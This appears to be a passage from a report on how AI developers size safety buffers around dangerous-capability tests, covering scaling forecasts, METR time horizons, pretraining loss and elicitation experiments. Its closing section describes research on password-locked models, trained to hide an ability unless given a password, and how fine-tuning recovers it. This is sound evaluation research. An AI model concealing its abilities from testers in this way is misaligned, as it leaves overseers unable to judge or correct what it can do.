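METR later replaced the sum over levels with a curve of success against task length. In the version METR (2026) describes, the horizon at success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A threshold of "ten hours" means little without a success rate, because a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

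### Turning compute into a score

Evaluators who know how a score rises with compute can calculate where to put the trigger. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100% as compute grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models this with a logistic curve, in which a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

On a logistic curve, the log-odds of success rise in a straight line. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They are 0 at a success rate of 50% and about 1.39 at 80%.

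Suppose experts have established that a model is dangerous once it succeeds at 80% of the tasks, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. The developer wants a 6x buffer in effective compute, or about 2.58 doublings. If each doubling adds 1 to the log-odds, the trigger should be set at 1.39 − 2.58 = −1.19, a success rate of about 23%. If each doubling adds only 0.5, the trigger should be set at 1.39 − 1.29 = 0.10, or about 52%.

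| Log-odds gained per doubling | Trigger for a 6x buffer | Buffer if the trigger is at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.6x |
| 1 | 23% | 2.6x |
| 0.5 | 52% | 6.8x |
| 0.25 | 68% | 47x |

The last column shows that a pass mark alone is not enough to determine the size of the margin. Under these assumptions, a trigger at half the tasks, like the one Anthropic chose in 2023, could give a margin of less than one doubling of compute or almost six, depending on the slope. Anthropic's one-in-ten rule would change these figures, but evaluators would still need to know the slope.

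Evaluators have some control over the slope. In the Rosetta Stone model, it reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, so scores rise slowly on a test with a broad mix. On a steep test, the trigger for a 6x buffer might be at 2%, which is hard to tell from zero. On a flatter test, the trigger is easier to measure, but each point of error corresponds to a larger difference in compute. If testers misjudge the score by five points either way, an intended 6x buffer could be anywhere from 5x to 7.4x when the slope is 1, and from 4.5x to 7.9x when it is 0.5.

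All this assumes that the slope that evaluators estimate from smaller models stays the same up to the danger line, and that someone has already located that line.

### How luck moves the trigger

A model's measured score also depends on luck. Under Anthropic's one-in-ten rule, a model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten tries with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it passes the task about 65% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 5% passes about 40% of the time.

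Anthropic's alarm needed passes on three of five tasks. If a model had a true success rate of 10% on each task, and its attempts were independent, the alarm would go off about 77% of the time. At a 5% success rate, it would still go off 32% of the time. The rule separates these two models poorly, and a developer that didn't like the first result could run the test again. METR gave this as a reason to avoid "at least once" rules and use average success rates instead.

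METR also used averages because its tasks were mostly routine ones that an autonomous system would have to complete dozens of in sequence. A system that succeeds at each task only 10% of the time would almost never get through a long sequence. METR agreed that a low success rate could matter for a task such as designing a weapon, where one success among many attempts may be enough. It suggested giving the model ten times the budget and letting the model allocate it among attempts.

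The protocol also accounts for chance when a result is close to the threshold. To be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold, a developer has to repeat all the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below it, correcting for having chosen when to stop. Otherwise, the developer treats the model as above the threshold. METR saw little point in requiring 99% confidence, because it was much less sure that the threshold was in the right place than that the score was accurate.

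Repeating a task many times adds little information about how a model would do on other tasks of the same length, because a model tends to either succeed consistently at a particular task or fail consistently. In METR's later data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given only the length of the task. To find out how good a model is at day-long tasks in general, evaluators need more day-long tasks, which are expensive.

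### A model of late detection

Chance errors can make a result too high or too low, but tests for dangerous capabilities also tend to miss capabilities that are present. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled the consequences mathematically. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, which assumes that such a scale has already been found. Tests have a certain sensitivity at each level, and evaluators report the highest level that any test has detected. Since the model allows for no false alarms, their estimate can be too low but never too high.

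If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that tests have found nothing in the top d units of a model's true danger is e^(−kd), and the average estimate is about 1/k too low. The researchers call this shortfall the bias, and the delay between a model's crossing the threshold and the tests' detecting it the lag.

In their first example the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. The better set of tests is four times as sensitive as the weaker one. The expected lag is 0.5 steps with the better tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones. The weaker tests also have just under a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing.

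The results get worse if evaluators have not built tests for higher levels. If sensitivity collapses just above the threshold, at level 6, the weaker tests have a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether. If sensitivity collapses below the threshold, that chance exceeds 80%, even for evaluators with excellent tests at lower levels. But if evaluators put all their effort into tests for severe danger, they cannot detect models approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

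A developer can use the same formula to size a buffer. Their figures correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger. For a 90% chance that the alarm has gone off by the time a model reaches the danger line, the developer has to set the trigger 1.15 units below the line with the more sensitive tests and 4.6 units below it with the less sensitive ones. Danger starts at 5 on this scale, so the second trigger would be at 0.4, low enough for almost any model to set it off. At some point, it makes more sense to improve the tests than to enlarge the buffer.

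Developers cannot look up their own value of k. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, but concluded that they could not tell from the results how sensitive the tests were. They also warned that danger might rise along an S-shaped curve as general capability grows. A buffer fitted to the slow early part of that curve would be too small for the steep middle.

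### The margin in arguments that a model is safe

Buffers also have a role in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call the simplest kind an inability argument, in which the developer claims that its model could not cause a catastrophe even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction.

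To make the argument, a red team (testers who play the part of attackers) works out how someone could use the model to do serious harm. It then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans could do. The developer fine-tunes the model on these tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails at them.

Two further premises are that the model will remain incapable after the test, even as people modify it or it learns from use, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous uses as real attackers will be. Red teams inevitably miss some of these, so Clymer and colleagues would have developers show a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the real task, and it has to be large enough to cover what the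 red team overlooked.

Clymer and colleagues consider this a strong argument when the margin is large, as with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that nobody expects to cause a catastrophe however cleverly people prompt it. But they consider it weak for more capable systems. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too, so its developer would have no margin to show and would have to rely on safeguards or on evidence that the model behaves well.

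*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* goes further and argues that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has found them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that established methods can't provide high-confidence estimates of worst-case risk. These limits don't invalidate the GPT-2 argument, but they show that confidence in it comes mostly from past experience of how much improvements in tools have raised models' performance. A developer has to compare those past gains with the margin it measured, which it can't do if the difficulty scale is uneven.

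### Whether warning signs come first

Every trigger below the danger line rests on the assumption that models will show some lesser ability well before the dangerous one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defends this assumption on logical grounds. It describes these precursors as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform the dangerous action, and proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of them to serve as penultimate red lines.

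Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, split the assumption into parts that can fail separately. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous capability. Evaluators must have a valid test for the precursor and elicit it fully. The compute gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability must also be large enough, given how often the developer tests, for someone to notice the precursor in time.

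Barnett and Thiergart accept that models are likely to gain some abilities before others. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers have no general method for showing that one ability must come before another, and a model may reach the same end by a route that people would not take. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify proxy tasks for human misuse if they understand the threat as well as the attackers do, but see no way yet to justify them for AI systems acting on their own.

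Even a necessary precursor may give little warning of a dangerous ability. The two could depend on some third factor and appear together when a model acquires it, or a new training method could improve both at once. Developers also can't count on learning from experience how large the gap between them usually is, because there may be few generations of models before a dangerous one.

The gap depends partly on what evaluators measure. In its analysis of cyber attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the success rates of the stages, since an attack fails if any necessary stage does. If an attack has 20 equally hard stages, and a model is considered dangerous when it completes the whole attack half the time, a dangerous model needs a success rate of 96.6% at each stage. If each doubling of compute adds 1 to the log-odds of success at each stage, a model with a sixth of the compute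 succeeds at each stage 68% of the time but completes the whole attack only about once in 2,000 attempts. Evaluators who test only complete attacks will see almost no successes at that point, even though the model can already do each stage more often than not.

This supports the claim that precursors exist, at least for tasks that people can break into stages, but not the claim that the gap is large. The calculation assumes that a model improves steadily with compute and has no shortcut past the difficult stages, and Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can guarantee this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed whether precursors always precede dangerous capabilities as an unresolved question.

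Some experiments on small models have measured the warning time directly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) based its warning on both a signal from inside the model and a partial improvement in its behaviour, because either alone gave false alarms in some conditions. The full ability appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the amount of training at which the warning appeared. The paper does not claim that this result carries over to frontier models. If it did, even a reliable precursor would give far too little notice to a developer that tests after every fourfold increase in compute.

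## Scaling curves and trends across models

A developer can estimate how far a score might rise before the next test from how scores have risen so far. It gives the same test to many models and plots each result against something it can forecast, such as training compute or release date. It then fits a curve to the results and follows it forward by the amount of progress it expects before the next test.

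Suppose a developer's newest model scores 30%, and the logistic curve predicts 45% for a model with four times the compute. Past models have scored up to 6 points above the curve, so the developer should plan for 51%. If the danger line is at 60%, it can go ahead with the training run. It should set its trigger at about 38%, because a model above that score could reach 60% with four times the compute, once the same 6 points are added to the curve's prediction.

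Developers know the compute of a training run before they start it, so plotting evaluation results against compute helps them decide whether to train a model. But the curve shifts whenever methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this in principle, although Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that measured the technique only on small models would underestimate its next large model.

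A plot of test scores against release date reflects every source of progress, but a forecast from it depends on the industry keeping up its pace. Researchers can also plot scores on a difficult test against a general index of capability built from many cheaper tests.

### Forecasts from models already on the market

To fit a curve against compute, a developer would normally train a series of models of increasing size. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used standard benchmark scores from about 100 public models. A single weighted average of these scores, the first principal component (PC-1), captured about 80% of the variation between models. Within each model family, such as Meta's Llama 2, the paper's ability measures rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

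Some model families got more ability out of the same compute than others. The researchers therefore converted each model's ability into the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it, a form of effective compute. They then fitted S-shaped curves linking this quantity to scores on harder tasks.

To check the method, they fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones they had left out. The predictions were close, even on some tasks where the weaker models did little better than chance. The method also worked for predicting how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using tools over many steps. But all of these models came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after the main training run, and the curves can't account for this kind of progress because none of the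 models they were fitted to had made it.

Pimpale and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), compared six ways of forecasting agents' benchmark scores. Two predicted the score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. This measure was either PC-1 or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. In tests on existing models, the method that predicted PC-1 from release date did best. The method that predicted the Arena rating from release date came a close second, and the researchers used it for frontier models.

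Researchers forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that a model with little elicitation would solve 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the first forecast was about 6 points too high. The second was about 20 points too low, since the same model solved 74.4% with the very simple agent that the benchmark's maintainers use to compare models. If each doubling of compute adds 1 to the log-odds of success, the second error equals 0.9 of a doubling, or about a third of the doublings in a sixfold compute buffer. The researchers had warned that their method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer on each answer.

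### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend plotted against model release date. The original study, from March 2025, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 16 hours. All are self-contained, and a computer can score them.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and calculates the geometric mean of the successful times. They average about five years of relevant experience but know less about a task's background than someone who does similar work every day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that the times are probably too long.

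METR runs a model six times on each task and checks the results for cheating before it fits its curve of success against task length. A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third every time and failed another third every time.

The time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

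In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to the task set and removed 15, for a total of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed.

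The table shows the buffer calculated from METR's revised doubling times if the danger line is METR's one-month horizon (167 hours) and the developer tests every six months.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9x | 88 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6x | 64 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2x | 40 hours |

The choice of starting year alone changes the trigger by more than a factor of two. METR's confidence interval for the middle row is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of 2.2x to 3.3x.

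The developer also has to allow for error in measuring each model. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so the true figure could be 2.3 times the estimate. Allowing for that error would lower the trigger in the middle row from 64 hours to 28. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which changed its measurements again.

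### When models outrun the longest tasks

Even 28 hours was beyond what METR could measure with this task set. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit is.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already close to that point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take almost 16 months.

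In mid-January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached half the forecast horizon within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. A developer extrapolating from Opus 4.5's five hours with the 131-day doubling time would have expected about seven and a half hours from the next model. That figure is within the interval for Opus 4.6, so the test couldn't establish whether the trend had broken.

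Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest update in November. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

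Models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on tasks that a computer can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend based on computer-scored tasks may therefore make models look closer to automating research than they are. This adds no safety margin for dangers that depend only on computer-scored tasks, as parts of hacking do.

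### Other scales

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months.

The institute also measures progress with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compared models released over 18 months at the same computing budget. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, or about half a step per month. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas a developer extrapolating the earlier trend would have expected an average of about 11 steps. Mythos Preview had a larger computing budget, which accounts for part of the difference, but the best single run in the earlier study had reached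 only 22 steps.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, builds it from many benchmarks of different difficulty, so it remains usable as long as some of them are still hard. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3 at 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026. It estimates that leading models gain 16.6 points a year, according to Ivanov in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The interval for GPT-5.4 Pro is about 5 points wide, or three and a half months of progress at that rate, which is much narrower than METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

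The index is therefore better for forecasting the next model's score, but it is less closely connected to risk. It measures whatever the benchmarks have in common, and the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A developer could predict to within a few months when its models will reach 170 without knowing whether a model with that score is dangerous.

Progress is also faster on some measures than others. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on work under such conditions. A developer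 that sizes a biology buffer from progress in programming could make it far too large. Sizing a cyber-attack buffer from a slower measure is more dangerous, because the buffer would be too small.

### Sudden jumps

All these forecasts assume that scores rise smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects tasks on which they apparently don't. Small models scored no better than chance, and scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size. A developer with only the small models would have had no upward trend to extrapolate.

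Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability to the scoring rules. If a test counts only entirely correct answers, steady progress on each part can look like a sudden jump, as it does in a test that counts only complete cyber attacks. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models improved steadily with size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

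The problem remains for safety buffers because real harm can also be all-or-nothing, since one wrong step can ruin a weapon. One possible remedy is to score the steps separately, fit a curve to those scores and calculate the chance of completing the whole task. This works less well for multiple-choice tests. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a forecast for these tests also has to predict how a model divides its probability among the wrong answers, which changes less regularly with scale.

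Fine-tuning offers another way to predict a jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models on a task made the jump appear in smaller models, and that more training data made it appear in smaller models still. They fitted a curve to this shift to predict where the jump would occur without fine-tuning. On standard tests, this worked using models with as little as a quarter of the compute needed for the jump. That much warning would just cover the fourfold testing interval in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but not the sixfold buffer. The developer would also need training examples for the dangerous task, and those examples may be hazardous themselves.

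Fast rises in scores, whatever their cause, make a safety buffer stated in months less reliable. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI. It scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

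The score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 1% to 70.3% in eight months, an increase of about 0.68 in log-odds each month. If a score of 50% meant danger, a developer that wanted six months' notice at that pace would have needed a trigger at 1.6%, which is barely distinguishable from failure. If it had expected half that pace, it would have put the trigger at 11% and had only three months' notice. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for anything dangerous, and developers could train for such puzzles once the test was public. But attackers and developers also choose what to train for, and a developer in March could not have predicted from earlier scores on the test how steep the curve would be.

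### From compute to months

When a buffer is stated in compute, how long it lasts matters only if the developer has to do something that takes time. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a buffer of b lasts 12 × ln(b)/ln(g) months. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses growth of 9x a year to illustrate normal progress and 81x to illustrate a doubled rate. The table also includes the company's earlier informal estimate of 35x.

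| Growth per year | How long a 6x buffer lasts | Buffer needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9x | 9.8 months | 3x |
| 35x | 6.0 months | 5.9x |
| 81x | 4.9 months | 9x |

When the rate of progress doubles, a developer has to square its buffer to keep the same amount of time. At 81x a year, it would need a buffer of 36x to get 9.8 months.

If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, it has to test more often as progress speeds up. But a time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and security work or laboratory trials take months. Faster progress therefore leaves developers less time for this work within a fixed compute buffer, so they have to build safeguards earlier or be willing to pause.

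METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier pace was 9x a year, a 6x buffer would now last about 3 to 7.5 months. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

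### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that bear directly on buffers measured in effective compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are models before reinforcement learning. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take a text the model hasn't seen and look up the probability it gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). They then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower figure means better prediction. Log-perplexity is also known as pretraining loss, and it is the kind of quantity Anthropic proposed in 2023 for measuring effective compute.

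Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed data for METR on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the following nine months than in the previous four years. The acceleration ranges from about four to ten times depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

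Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At 0.70, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 49.7%, and at 0.68, 50.7%. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take almost 11 months at the old rate and just under seven weeks at the new one. A developer that had set a buffer of 0.02 in 2025 and expected it to last nearly a year would instead have had less than seven weeks to run its tests and prepare its safeguards.

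However, OpenAI's pretraining probably improved much more slowly before 2026 than the normal rate of 9x a year. If each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by the same amount, making the loss fall seven times as fast requires seven times as many doublings a year. Starting from 9x, effective compute would have to grow about six-million-fold a year, which isn't credible. In support of this, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

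If that is right, the rate may soon fall again. But a catch-up is still a problem for a fixed buffer, because the developer can make several years' worth of ordinary improvement between consecutive releases. Tests at fixed steps of effective compute during training would detect this, while tests scheduled according to past releases could come too late.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining loss also fails to capture gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. At the frontier's pace of 16.6 points a year, that 22-point difference amounts to about 16 months of progress. A developer that measured its sixfold buffer by pretraining loss would have recorded almost no change between the two models.

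Ivanov tried to measure how fast reasoning models improve when their base models don't, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear model predicted each one's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% (interval 35% to 75%) as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the result also applied to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a developer's buffer would still shrink at about half the usual speed after it stopped improving its base models.

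Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary, one drawback is that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

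Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. They would therefore appear closer to a shared limit than OpenAI's models even if both predicted text equally well. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did, by using a measure that doesn't depend on how a model splits text.

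Techkoll reports that a METR research note of 5 December found no change of pace in either the Epoch index or METR's own index to match the break in the loss data. METR tentatively explains that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, so benchmark scores can improve while loss barely changes, or loss can improve while scores barely change. For the same company in the same year, a buffer based on the loss trend could therefore be several times larger or smaller than one based on the index trend.

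No one knows how dangerous a model with a given loss is, either. In response to OpenAI's chart, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

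### A threshold based on speed

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold for automated AI research based on the speed of AI progress, so no one has to decide which test score is dangerous. A company would cross it if a model made AI progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. These figures are meant to be compatible with the thresholds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already written. Three months at five times the usual speed produce 15 months of progress, a year more than usual. At the doubled rate in Anthropic's threshold, gaining the same extra year takes twelve months.

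An auditor calculates the speed of progress by dividing the gain in index points between two of a company's leading models by the time between their releases, then compares the result with a fixed earlier trend. The trend has to stay fixed because steady acceleration would otherwise keep raising the standard, and the company might never cross the threshold.

The paper applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Mythos scored 161, 16 points above Opus 4.5, which had come out 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 gives 3.3 times, but the two came out only two months apart, and small errors matter over such short periods. Even in the comparison with Opus 4.5, if each score could be off by two points, the 2.7 ratio could be anything from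 2.0 to 3.3, though still below 5.

The rule measures the speed of progress but can't identify its cause. A company that suddenly bought much more computing power could cross the threshold without any automation, although the paper argues that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever the cause. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so auditors would ideally use the date a model became available internally.

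The rule also measures only progress that was complete before the newest model could contribute to research. At five times the earlier trend, Anthropic's models would gain 20 points in the three months it takes to confirm that the threshold has been crossed, more than they gained in the year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A speed threshold therefore needs its own buffer. A developer could set the trigger at twice the trend, which Mythos had already reached.

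## Experiments that raise the elicitation effort on a fixed model

Developers can leave a model's base training unchanged and vary how hard they try to get good performance out of it. They test the model with a plain prompt and simple tools, then test it again with better tools, fine-tuning or more computation per answer. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much others could improve the model after release.

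Suppose a model scores 40% on a quick test and 52% after a month of extra elicitation work. If the developer has time only for the quick test on its next model, it can add 12 points to the result, provided it expects outsiders to put in about a month of work too. If it does the full month on every model, the score already includes that gain, and the developer needs an allowance only for what people will discover later. The experiment also gives some idea of how large that allowance should be, since a score that was still climbing when the testers stopped probably has more room to rise than one that had levelled off.

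### Early estimates of the gap

A five-point improvement can be large on one test and trivial on another. To compare techniques across tests, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts each improvement into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and C′ is the training compute that a model without it would need to reach the same score.

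In one example, a language model writes many solutions to a maths problem and a second model picks the best. Training the second model to check every step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times as much training compute had raised accuracy on the same test by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the compute-equivalent gain from checking every step is 200^(8/20), or about 8. A technique with an equally large effect on a dangerous ability would have used up the whole sixfold buffer that Anthropic published in the same year.

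| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10x |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200x |
| Training the second model to check each step | about 8 | 0.001% | unchanged |

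Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. For one combination of techniques on a hard maths test, the straight-line assumption gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. The measure becomes very large whenever extra training compute barely raises a score, even if the technique adds little. Gains probably don't multiply, so two techniques with gains of 8 and 10 would probably give a combined gain of less than 80. Davidson and colleagues advised developers to test with the best techniques available, treat the result as a lower bound and add a safety buffer.

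METR (2024) measured how much further training and better tools raise a model's score, to get rough numbers for the margin in its evaluation protocol. It gave agents built on GPT-4 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or looking up facts online. The model completed 5% of them before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 completed 30% with the same simple tools. METR then added more tools and trained a second model, on almost 9,000 human ratings, to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

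If each doubling of training compute adds 1 to the log-odds of success, OpenAI's work had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 4.3, and METR's the same effect as multiplying it by 1.3. A developer that tests a half-finished model would therefore need a much larger safety buffer than one that tests a finished model. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a well-trained agent dramatically more capable, though it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Its staff had spent only a day or two on the raw model, which may have inflated the estimate for OpenAI's work. They could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which may have made the estimate for METR's work too low.

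### Recovering a hidden ability

In an experiment like METR's, nobody knows the model's best possible score. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this by training models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They could tell how much each method had missed by comparing its score with the score the model got with the password.

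Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, including some locked behind different passwords. When the researchers could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the model's initial attempts were good enough.

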